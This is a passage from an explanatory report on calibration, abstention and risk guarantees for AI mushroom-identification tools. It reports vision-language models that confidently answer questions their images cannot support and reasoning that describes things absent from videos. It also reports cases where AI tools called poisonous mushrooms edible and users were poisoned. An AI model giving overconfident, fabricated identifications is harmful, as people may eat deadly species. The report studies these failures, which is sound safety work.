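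Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, deals with this by measuring how far the threshold moves when one photograph leaves the calibration set. If K is the largest such move, counted in ranked photographs, the target needs an allowance of

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

For a target of 5%, 999 photographs and an average K of 5, the allowance is 0.95 percentage points, and Angelopoulos gives the limit on selective risk as the sum of target and allowance, 5.95%. But Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the algebra supports only the target plus the allowance divided by coverage. This limit rises as the tool answers fewer photographs, and reaches 14.5% (5% + 9.5%) if it answers 10% of them.

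Wang and colleagues also constructed a case in which an earlier method exceeded its target error rate because it chose the loosest threshold that looked safe on the calibration data. (Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm accounts for this kind of choice by dividing δ among its rounds.) Wang and colleagues' own method starts from a strict threshold that has passed on separate data, then loosens it so that the tool can answer a limited number of additional photographs. This number can be small. If the tool answers 40% of photographs with 1% errors at the strict threshold, the target is 5% and there are 1,000 calibration photographs, one version of their formula allows it to answer only 16 more of them, which raises coverage from 40% to less than 42%.

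### 150,000 answers without an error

However good the method, a small sample can't prove that an error is very rare. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. They credit it to Hanley. The formula is accurate enough when n is above 30.

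The forager's target of 1 in 50,000, which came from weighing a $20 meal against a possible poisoning, therefore requires

n = 3 × 50,000 = 150,000

Showing with 95% confidence that the false-edible rate is below 1 in 50,000 takes about 150,000 "edible" answers without a false-edible error. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 237,000 answers. A tool whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 50,000 would fail the error-free test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a tool would need a true error rate of about 1 in 1.4 million.

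Only photographs on which the tool gives an answer count. At 5% coverage, a developer would need about 3 million photographs to get 150,000 answers, and experts would have to identify the mushrooms in those 150,000. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes more generally that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage. Quesma's whole test had only 1,040 photographs, so even if a model had called none of them edible by mistake, the bound would have been about 1 in 350. For one species with 20 photographs, a perfect result is consistent with an error rate as high as 14%.

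The answers must also be independent, so ten photographs of one mushroom can't count as ten tests. Zhang's veto study therefore grouped related images into clusters, and its 4,567 calibration records formed only 183 of them. With a threshold that removed no correct answers in calibration, the probability of removing any in a new cluster was at most 1/184, or about 0.5%. That guarantee limits how many correct answers the veto removes, but the same counting method would apply to dangerous answers.

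Conformal risk control appears to need fewer specimens because it controls the average error rate over many calibrations, rather than giving 95% confidence in one particular tool. With no errors, its formula requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 1/50,000, or at least 49,999 specimens.

A developer can further reduce the number of specimens needed by testing only poisonous ones. In the earlier example of 10 death caps among 1,000 mushrooms, the tool met the target if it called at most 0.18% of death caps edible. Testing about 1,700 death caps without an error would be enough to show that. But this relies on knowing that death caps make up 1% of the mushrooms people photograph. If they make up 20%, the false-edible rate has to be below about 1 in 14,000, and the test needs about 42,000 death caps. A season with unusually many death caps could therefore invalidate the guarantee from the smaller test at a time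 when foragers need it.

### Rare species behind a good average

A tool can meet its target error rate on average while failing on nearly every specimen of a rare species. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) demonstrates this with Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with very few pictures. It compares several ways of building sets of candidate species that contain the true one 90% of the time overall.

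| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species that their own sets contain at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One cutoff, with each score divided by how common the species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate cutoff for each species | 780 | 0 |

The counts are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. But the first row shows how an app could give short, mostly correct lists and still usually omit a rare poisonous plant.

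Separate cutoffs solve the problem in theory, but they produce sets too large to use. For a 90% target, a species needs at least nine calibration photographs. With fewer, the required position in the ranking doesn't exist, so the method adds the species to every set. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier test on the same collection, found that some species fell short of the target even with separate cutoffs, partly because they had so few photographs for calibration and testing.

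*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) offers a compromise. Its method guarantees average coverage across species, either counting every species equally or giving more weight to those the developer chooses. On 330 of the better-photographed Pl@ntNet species, with a target of 95%, its sets contained 4.4 species on average, compared with 263 when each species had its own cutoff. Another test, with a target of 90%, gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. The weighted average was 66% with the standard method and 90% with the new one.

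A foraging app could give extra weight to deadly species. If death caps had half the total weight and the target were 95%, the sets could omit the death cap from at most 5% / 0.5 = 10% of death-cap photographs. That is a guarantee for one species, but 10% is far above 0.18%. Small samples also force the method to build larger sets. With 20 death caps in the calibration set, it must first take 0.5 / 20 = 2.5 percentage points off the 5% allowance. Giving one species more weight leaves less for the others, so a developer can't protect 49 poisonous species this way at once.

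### Species the model has never seen

Some species on the classifier's list may have no calibration photographs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' method assumes the worst about these species, and if their combined weight exceeds the allowed error, every set contains every listed species. The developer can reduce their weight to avoid this, but then the guarantee does little to limit errors on them.

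A species missing from the list is a worse problem, because no set can contain it. If the calibration photographs include only listed species, the guarantee doesn't apply to unlisted ones.

The best available remedy is to include unlisted species in the calibration set in the proportion that users will meet them, and to count an "edible" answer for a poisonous one as a false-edible error. The threshold then accounts for these errors. Developers could try this on Danish fungi using FungiTastic's "unknown" species.

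The remedy depends on the calibration set having the right proportion of unlisted species. Suppose they make up 2% of the calibration photographs and the tool gives half of them a listed name, which causes one wrong name per 100 photographs. In a region where unlisted species make up 10% of photographs, the same tool would give five wrong names per 100. The calibration set also needs a toxicity label for each specimen, and no such label exists for most of the world's mushrooms.

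### New regions and seasons

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) sets out the four assumptions behind conformal risk control: the losses have a maximum, more caution never increases them, the most cautious setting always meets the target, and the new case is exchangeable with the calibration data. A mushroom app can satisfy the first three by design, since it can always abstain, but the fourth depends partly on the weather, which affects which mushrooms grow.

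A guarantee on selective risk could fail in a season with many more poisonous mushrooms, because more of the "edible" answers would be wrong. But a guarantee on the false-edible rate would still hold, as long as the poisonous species and the kind of photographs stayed the same. Neither guarantee would carry over from Denmark to southern China, where the deadly species are different.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that aren't exchangeable. Weighted forms of conformal prediction can also give more influence to calibration photographs that resemble the new ones, such as those taken in the same month or habitat. But no weighting can help with *Amanita exitialis* if the calibration set contains no photographs of it.

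Another remedy is to keep checking after release. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a certificate computed from a moving window of recent cases. The certificate is an upper bound on wrong answers per case divided by a lower bound on coverage. If there is at most one wrong answer per 100 photographs and the tool answers at least 40 of them, the selective risk is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. The bounds remain valid however often the developer checks them, so the app could stop giving verdicts as soon as the certificate rises above its target.

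The certificate requires the true species for recent photographs, but an expert may take days to identify them, by which time someone who ate a death cap would already be ill. Certifying an error rate of 1 in 50,000 would still require a window of about 150,000 recent "edible" answers, and the season might be over before that many had accumulated.

A fall in coverage is quicker to spot because noticing it requires no expert. In Ortiz's video test, coverage fell when the model saw fewer frames, although the error rate among its answers hardly changed. A developer could treat a sudden rise in abstentions as a warning that the photographs have changed. But abstentions won't rise if the tool confidently mistakes a new species for a familiar one.

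### Photographing again until an answer comes

The guarantees assume that each specimen gets one photograph, chosen in the same way as in the calibration set. If the tool abstains, the user may crop the picture, move the mushroom into better light, or try again. The tool then answers whichever photograph happens to pass the threshold, which breaks the assumption.

Suppose a tool calls a death cap edible in 1% of photographs, calls it poisonous in 9% and abstains on 90%. It calls edible mushrooms edible in 90% of photographs and abstains on the rest. The table uses 1,000 specimens, 10 of them death caps, and assumes that attempts are independent of each other.

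| | One photograph each | Up to five, stopping at the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edible mushrooms called edible | 891 | 990 |
| Death caps called edible | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Share of "edible" answers that are death caps | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 2,400 |

Relying on an "edible" answer is almost four times as risky, even though the tool behaves the same way on every photograph. Most edible mushrooms get an answer on the first attempt, so the extra attempts mainly add answers about death caps and other difficult specimens. Photographs of one specimen usually resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

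A developer can include resubmission in the calibration by treating all the photographs of a specimen as one case, much as Zhang treats a cluster of images. The loss would be 1 if the tool called a poisonous specimen edible in any of, say, five photographs. A stricter threshold cannot increase this loss, so conformal risk control still applies. The threshold would have to be stricter than for single photographs, and the developer would need several realistic photographs of every specimen.

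The app would also have to enforce the limit of five without turning away a user who has since dug up the base of the stem. It could ask for the missing view and assess all the pictures together, so that a new photograph adds evidence instead of giving the user another independent chance. But the app can't always tell whether two photographs show the same mushroom, and it can't count the attempts someone makes with a different app.

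## Whether current models abstain

A developer can test a foraging app on mushrooms and set a confidence threshold below which it abstains. A general chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so whether it declines to name a mushroom depends largely on its vision-language model. Tests published in 2026 show that these models often answer questions that can't be answered from the picture. Most of the tests used everyday photographs, computer-generated rooms or simulated videos rather than pictures of mushrooms, so they give only indirect evidence about species identification.

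### Asking whether the photograph is good enough

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs. The questions asked for a count, the text on a sign, a colour or shape, or the position of something. Half could be answered from the photograph. For the other half, the model should have abstained, usually because the relevant detail was too small to make out or hidden behind something else.

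He and Chen first gave each model only the photograph and the question. In a separate query, they asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer that question from the image. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions when simply asked them | Judged those questions unanswerable in the separate query | Wrongly judged answerable questions unanswerable in the separate query |
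|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |

In the separate query, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly every inadequate photograph, but it also rejected most of the good ones. GPT-5.4-mini's answers were more useful because it rejected far fewer good photographs, although it missed a few more bad ones.

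Questions about colour, texture and shape are the closest to species identification. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each abstained on only 1 of the 42 unanswerable questions of this kind, and Gemini on 11.

One language model wrote the questions and another checked them. A person reviewed 100 of the questions and found 93 of the labels clearly correct. Some questions had wording that gave away whether they had an answer, and He and Chen removed these, which made the test harder than a random sample of questions would be. This makes it a closer match for mushroom identification, where "what is this?" is worded the same whether or not the photograph is adequate.

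### Hidden objects and misleading views

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about computer-generated rooms. The choices included "Cannot determine", which the models were told to pick if the image lacked enough evidence. In the unanswerable questions, another object covered more than 95% of the object being asked about.

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best balance, with a recall of 51.4% and a precision of 61.8%. GPT-4o abstained more often, with a recall of 63.6% and a precision of 41.9%, while GPT-5-mini had a recall of only 8.4%. No model scored above 55% on both measures. Abstaining at random would have given a precision of 22%, so the models did better than chance.

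In other scenes, both objects were visible but the camera's position was misleading. For example, a small chair close to the camera could look bigger than a large one further away. Seven of the eight models picked the object that looked larger in 55% to 68% of these cases. They rarely abstained, and again none exceeded 55% on both measures. Careful geometry can sometimes recover the true sizes from these views, so abstaining isn't always right.

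The misleading views are a better parallel for a death cap whose volva is underground, because nothing in the photograph looks absent.

### Inviting "I don't know"

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of cases built from simulated physics videos. One case in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall blocks the view, the video stops before the outcome is settled, or the question asks for something that the video can't provide. They scored the models with the formula

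score = accuracy × (correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

A false abstention is an abstention on an answerable case. A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.292. Pramono and colleagues then repeated the test, telling the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Correct abstention, no invitation | Correct abstention, invited | False abstention, invited | Accuracy, before and after |
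|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 63%, 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% | 72%, 72% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 9% | 57% | 1.9% | 69%, 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% | 65%, 66% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 47%, 46% |

Inviting models to abstain barely reduced most models' accuracy on answerable questions about the physics videos. The drop was larger with the computer-generated rooms. When Zhang and colleagues made GPT-5-mini check the evidence and the viewpoint before answering, its recall rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. The drop was larger possibly because many of the answerable rooms had partly hidden objects, whereas the answerable physics videos showed the whole outcome. Mushroom photographs are more like the rooms, since even a good one usually leaves something out of view.

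All 16 models in *TRAPSBench* abstained more often when the problem was in the question than when it was in the video, typically by a factor of about four. A question about the colour of a ball that doesn't exist is easier to reject than a sensible question about a ball hidden behind a wall. Foragers nearly always ask sensible questions, so the model has to find the problem in the picture.

### Reading doubt from a model's internal activity

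As a model processes a picture and a question, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can test whether these numbers differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. "Internal doubt" is shorthand for such a difference and doesn't imply that the model feels unsure.

He and Chen recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. They averaged them separately over answerable and unanswerable training questions. The line from the unanswerable average to the answerable one gives a direction, d, and its midpoint is c. A new question with activations h gets the score

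(h − c) · d

before rescaling. A positive score puts it on the answerable side. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for answerable questions and (1, 2) for unanswerable ones. The direction is then (1, 0) and the midpoint (3, 2). A photograph with activations (1.5, 6) scores −1.5, so this test, called a probe, classes the question as unanswerable.

For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a direction found with the yes-or-no query also separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model answered directly. The AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 on the yes-or-no queries. Yet when answering directly, the model abstained on only 13.3% of unanswerable questions.

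Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of physics problem and tested them on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best layer for each test after seeing the results. But the probes worked about as well on cases the model had answered confidently, so they weren't just detecting upcoming abstentions.

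### Why the answer can ignore it

A probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. The next word depends on all of the model's activations, and other patterns in them may make an ordinary answer more likely. He and Chen suspect that training strengthens those patterns by rewarding substantive answers.

Pramono and colleagues tested whether the doubt signal affects abstention by adding a multiple of the direction that points towards "unanswerable" at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B while the model was writing. When the prompt invited the model to say "I don't know", abstention on answerable cases rose from 11% to 54%. Without the invitation, it rose only from 0% to 1%. The signal can therefore cause abstention, but the ordinary prompt seems to block this effect in Qwen. The same change to LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B raised abstention from 13% to 50% without any invitation.

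Written reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in its reasoning before giving 24% of a sample of its unjustified answers. Across six models, 87% to 99% of sampled unjustified answers described things that weren't in the video. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about the stems in the hemlock photograph.

A model's activations may also contain no useful sign of doubt when a picture is misleading. In the rooms with misleading views, Zhang and colleagues could easily recover from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations which object looked larger, but could barely recover which one actually was. They probed for the right answer, not doubt, so the activations might still contain a warning signal. But if a photo of another species produces the same activations as a straw mushroom, a better way of expressing doubt won't correct the name.

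### The score for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because benchmarks reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess about a mushroom has a 30% chance of being right. The expected scores are

Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

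"I don't know": 0

Guessing wins at any probability above zero. If developers choose models by such scores, they will tend to choose the ones that guess.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. It beats abstaining only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8. This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. Matching the forager's threshold of 1 in 50,000 would require a penalty of 49,999 points for a wrong "edible" if a right one earns one point.

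*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. In an experiment with four leading models of the time, they tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about rankings would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the second answer was used only to help pick the better guess.

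Mushroom tests can create the same incentive. Quesma's ranking by correct names, for example, gave Muse Spark 1.2 no credit for declining to guess.

### How much does scoring explain?

Inviting models to abstain had a large effect in *TRAPSBench*, which fits the argument, since a model trained to guess in exams might still abstain when told that it may. But GPT-5-mini rarely chose "Cannot determine" in the computer-generated rooms, although the instructions allowed it. Either its training to guess outweighs the permission to abstain, or it often fails to detect that evidence is missing. Better scoring at the end of training would help less with the second problem.

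Benchmarks aren't the only possible cause either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing, but also points to training on human ratings that favour confident answers, and to fine-tuning that makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays at that stage. This bound applies to arbitrary facts, and a species' appearance is not arbitrary, so the bound is of little use for estimating how often a model will misname a mushroom.

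A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. There is little reason to expect a stated penalty of 49,999 points to work. The experiment changed only the prompts of models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how a model trained under the new scoring would behave.

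OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, says that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model. Greater accuracy therefore won't eliminate the problem. For example, a photograph may leave out the only feature that separates two species.

### Training on unanswerable questions

Training can greatly increase abstention on questions like those in the training data. He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a decision, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before its explanation and answer. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 13.3% to 86.0%, but the model also stopped attempting 20 of the 150 answerable questions (13.3%). He and Chen counted attempts, so the result doesn't show how many of those 20 the model would have answered correctly.

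The improvement was much smaller on other benchmarks. The share of questions on which the model correctly chose between answering and abstaining rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on one and from 50.6% to 55.4% on another, only a little better than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their computer-generated rooms, and its overall accuracy did not fall. For hidden objects, its recall rose from 69.3% to 94.7% and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 53.1% to 74.6%. When the view was misleading, the model stopped choosing the object that merely looked larger, but it answered correctly in only 13.8% of cases and abstained in the rest. The test rooms were new but of the same kind as the training rooms.

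A developer who wants a model to abstain on mushrooms will therefore probably have to train it on mushroom photographs. Mycologists would have to mark which photographs show enough to identify the species, which is harder than labelling the species.

### Steering internal features

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They look for features that are more active when the model correctly abstains, and others that are more active when it correctly answers. While the model reads a new question, they strengthen three abstention features and weaken three answering features. The change is larger if the abstention features are already active, which limits needless refusals.

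On a benchmark of altered photographs and questions, LLaVA 1.6 with the method abstained on 50.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. A simple threshold on token probabilities did nearly as well, with 49.8% correct abstentions and 29.0% accuracy. Telling the model to abstain when unsure raised correct abstentions to 93.8% but cut accuracy on answerable questions to 6.1%.

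The results also depended on why a question had no answer. When the picture didn't match the question, steering raised correct abstention from 78.1% to 84.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 1.2 points. When the right answer was missing from the options, steering raised correct abstention only from 32.3% to 40.9%. The token-probability threshold reached 82.1% on those questions, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.1% to 58.4%. A mushroom whose species isn't on a classifier's list is more like a missing option than a mismatched picture, so steering looks weak in the case where foragers would need it.

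### Limiting the loss of right answers

Teaching a model to abstain can lose some right answers and correct some errors, and overall accuracy can hide these changes because they offset each other. Zhang's veto study counted both the losses and the corrections, and compared the veto with other ways of adding abstention to the same trained model. The counts below are from 5,626 ordinary questions.

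| Method | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, allowing no losses in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, allowing losses of up to 0.5% in calibration | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP, training with an added signal of how well image and text match | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

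The veto can only withhold answers, so it never corrects an error. Ordinary training caught many more unanswerable questions but lost 140 right answers.

The ranking was less clear on a new set of diagrams, where ordinary training was at least as good a choice as the veto. The veto lost none of the right answers to 912 ordinary questions at either setting. Training lost 4 right answers but corrected 5 wrong ones, and it abstained correctly 4.9 percentage points more often than the looser veto.

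A foraging app should limit how often it wrongly calls a species edible, but the veto limits how many answers are lost. At the looser setting, about a quarter of the unanswerable questions still got an answer.

### Asking for another view

When a model abstains, it stops trying, even though one more photograph might supply the missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 209 misleading views with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second picture from a better position raised the share of right answers from 25% to 51%. A map of how far away everything was, made from the original view, raised it only to 33%. The map also increased the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance, from 57% to 65%. Every original view was misleading, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second picture ever turns a good answer into a bad one.

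Models are worse at recognising that they need another picture than at choosing one. GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five views 70.9% of the time when asked to. In a combined task, it had to either answer correctly from a misleading view or abstain and then pick the most useful view. It succeeded in only 28.5% of cases, partly because it seldom abstained.

A mushroom app can ask every user for photos of the cap, the underside and the whole base of the stem before it gives any name, rather than waiting for the model to detect a poor view. This would take naturalists some extra time, but they would lose no right answers unless they gave up or had only one photograph.

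### From rooms and videos to mushrooms

Because Quesma hand-picked its examples, they can't show how often models abstain on mushrooms when they should. Measuring that would also require knowing which photographs were good enough to identify the species.

The causes of failure in He and Chen's photographs, details that are too small, hidden or cut off, are also familiar from mushroom pictures. But their questions usually name what to look for. Someone asked to count the birds on a distant wire can see that the birds are too small to count. A model asked "What mushroom is this?" isn't told to check the base of the stem. To notice that the base is missing, it has to connect the visible mushroom with a deadly look-alike and recall which feature separates them. Models might therefore abstain even less often on mushrooms than on everyday scenes.

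However, developers may have trained chatbots to be careful with mushrooms because they are a well-known danger. Most of the answers in Quesma's brown roll-rim example included a warning, although a model that names an edible species and adds a warning hasn't abstained. The abstention tests also left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, which Quesma tried on mushrooms. The exact rates from those tests are therefore unlikely to apply to current models identifying mushrooms.

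The benefit of asking separately about the evidence is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all 11 models that He and Chen tested, and inviting models to abstain had a similar effect on most of the models in *TRAPSBench*. A developer could ask the model whether the photograph shows the features needed to rule out every deadly look-alike before asking for a name. If the model behaved like Claude Haiku 4.5, it would reject more than half of the good photographs. That would be very frustrating for a naturalist, but a forager would only miss some safe food.

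Researchers could test this on fungi by photographing each specimen with and without the base of the stem in view, and having mycologists decide whether each picture shows enough to identify the species. Under the scoring formula from *TRAPSBench*, a model would then earn credit only if it named the species from the sufficient picture and abstained on the insufficient one.

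## What the user is told and who takes the referred cases

When a tool abstains, it still has to show the user a message, and the user then decides whether to cook the mushroom, throw it away or ask someone else. A strict threshold does little good if users mistake a cautious message for approval, and a referral helps only if an expert is available to take the case.

### Six messages for one photograph

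Suppose a forager photographs a pale mushroom from above, and grass hides the base of its stem. The model gives a probability of 55% to the paddy straw mushroom, 25% to the death cap and 13% to the grisette, which people also eat. The table has a sample message for each of six ways to report this result.

| Form | Sample message | What a hungry reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One name | "Paddy straw mushroom." | Takes the name as settled and looks for a recipe |
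| Ranked list | "1. Paddy straw mushroom, 55%. 2. Death cap, 25%. 3. Grisette, 13%." | Takes the top name as the answer, or adds up the edible ones and likes the odds |
| Set with the deadly candidates | "This could be a death cap, which is deadly. It could also be a paddy straw mushroom or a grisette." | Compares the mushroom with pictures online and rules out the death cap |
| Request for a missing view | "Dig out the whole stem and photograph its base." | Expects a good photograph to earn an "edible" verdict |
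| Refusal to judge edibility | "Probably a paddy straw mushroom. This app does not judge whether mushrooms are safe to eat." | Treats the second sentence as legal small print and looks up the name |
| Referral | "This app cannot identify your mushroom. Please ask an expert." | Thinks the app has failed and tries another one |

Giving only a single name is the worst of these, because it hides a one-in-four chance that the mushroom is a death cap. Adding an edibility rating makes it worse. Claypool quotes a moderator of a Facebook mushroom group whose friend found a large flush of mushrooms and checked them with Google Lens, which identified them as parasols and rated them "Choice edible". They were *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, which foragers call "the vomiter". The friend and their spouse ate a whole panful and were ill for hours. Claypool argues that apps should never attach an edibility rating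 to an AI identification.

A ranked list with percentages gives the reader more information, but readers may wrongly add up the percentages for the edible names. The two edible names total 68%, which sounds like good odds but is nowhere near a threshold of 1 in 50,000. A list without percentages doesn't show how strong the evidence is. When Quesma required such lists, a model that was guessing produced the same kind of list as one that had good evidence.

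Listing the death cap first in an unranked set deals with both problems, at least the first few times a user sees it. With a strict threshold, though, the same warning would appear for most pale gilled mushrooms, and a regular user might stop reading it.

Of the six messages, only the request for a photograph of the base of the stem can improve the evidence. But the volva, a cup around the base, may break off in the ground, and the second photograph will then show a clean stem that makes the mushroom seem safe. An app that asks for more views should tell the user beforehand that no photograph will lead it to call a mushroom edible.

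If a model names a species but refuses to judge its edibility, the user can still look up whether people eat it, as described earlier. A referral without an explanation withholds the name, but users may not recognise it as caution. Claypool points out that they may think an app that gives a vague answer is malfunctioning. They would be less likely to mistake the referral for a fault if it came with a reason, such as "The photograph doesn't show the base of the stem, and without it nobody can rule out a death cap."

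For a forager, the best message probably starts with what to do and then explains why: "Don't eat this. It could be a death cap, and the photograph doesn't show the part that would rule that out. Take the whole mushroom, including the base, to an expert." A naturalist would find this irritating and want the list of names. The app could show that list on a second screen, but foragers would be able to open it too.

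### A tentative answer in Japan

In November 2025, a man in his seventies went to hospital after using an AI tool to identify wild mushrooms. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he had picked them on 3 November in Shimokitayama, a village in Nara Prefecture, and thought they looked like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. The next day he took them to a local botanical garden to have them checked, but the staff were unavailable. He didn't want to wait, so he uploaded a photograph to the AI tool, which identified them as either shiitake or oyster mushrooms and described them as edible.

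He grilled and ate them and began vomiting about half an hour later. He recovered fully. The Wakayama Prefectural Museum of Natural History and Wakayama City's public health division identified the mushrooms as *tsukiyotake*, a poisonous species that people often confuse with edible ones.

The tool gave two possible names for the mushroom but stated without any doubt that it was edible. Both candidates were edible species, so a cook had no practical reason to care which was right, though some online commenters blamed the man for trusting an answer that named two mushrooms. The list was harmful because it omitted the poisonous look-alike. The answer also matched what the man already believed, which must have made it easier to accept.

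He had also tried to follow health agencies' advice by going to human experts first, and he turned to AI when he couldn't reach one. If a tool tells someone in his position to "ask an expert", it repeats advice he has already tried to follow, so it should also tell him not to eat the mushrooms until an expert is available.

### A warning in China

A user of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, ate a poisonous mushroom despite the chatbot's explicit warnings and suffered acute kidney failure. The OECD's AI-generated summary of the case attributes the harm to "blind trust" in the tool, which seems inconsistent with the user ignoring its warnings. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot named an edible species and added a caution, and the user believed the identification.

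If so, the case is weak evidence that people ignore warnings about poison. A general caution such as "never eat wild mushrooms without expert advice" applies to every mushroom, so it gives no information about this one. A specific warning such as "This may be a deadly webcap" would have, but the summary doesn't give the wording. The Zhejiang man whom Qianlong describes also had acute kidney failure, after an AI tool called his mushrooms non-toxic, and he may be the same person. The two accounts would be consistent if the "non-toxic" answer came with a standard disclaimer.

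People can learn from a bad answer, but they may be harmed first. Claypool recounts that an Ohio man needed emergency treatment in 2022 after eating deadly *Amanita* mushrooms from his back yard that an app had identified as edible. He told a newspaper that he wouldn't have picked them without his phone. When the app later called some other mushrooms edible, he didn't believe it. His case also suggests that apps can lead people to eat mushrooms they would otherwise have left alone.

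### Experiments on expressed uncertainty

We learn about cases like these because somebody fell ill, so they can't show how often a message works. Experiments can compare messages directly, but the best-known ones involve wildlife pictures and medical questions rather than food.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied what to tell people when a model defers to them. They used wildlife pictures from conservation work and a system that left some pictures to the model and passed the rest to a person. They varied whether the person saw the model's prediction and whether the person knew that the system had deferred. People judged the deferred pictures most accurately when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction.

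This makes sense because the system defers on pictures the model is likely to get wrong, and seeing a wrong guess can make a person more likely to agree with it. By that reasoning, "Probably a paddy straw mushroom, but please check" is a poor way to refer a case. A mycologist would do better to look at the photograph before seeing the tool's guess.

The result applies less well to foragers. Bondi and colleagues' participants could judge the pictures reasonably well by themselves, while the German laypeople surveyed earlier identified 2 mushrooms out of 12. Hiding the model's guess doesn't make someone who can't identify mushrooms any better at it, but it may make them more willing to ask somebody else.

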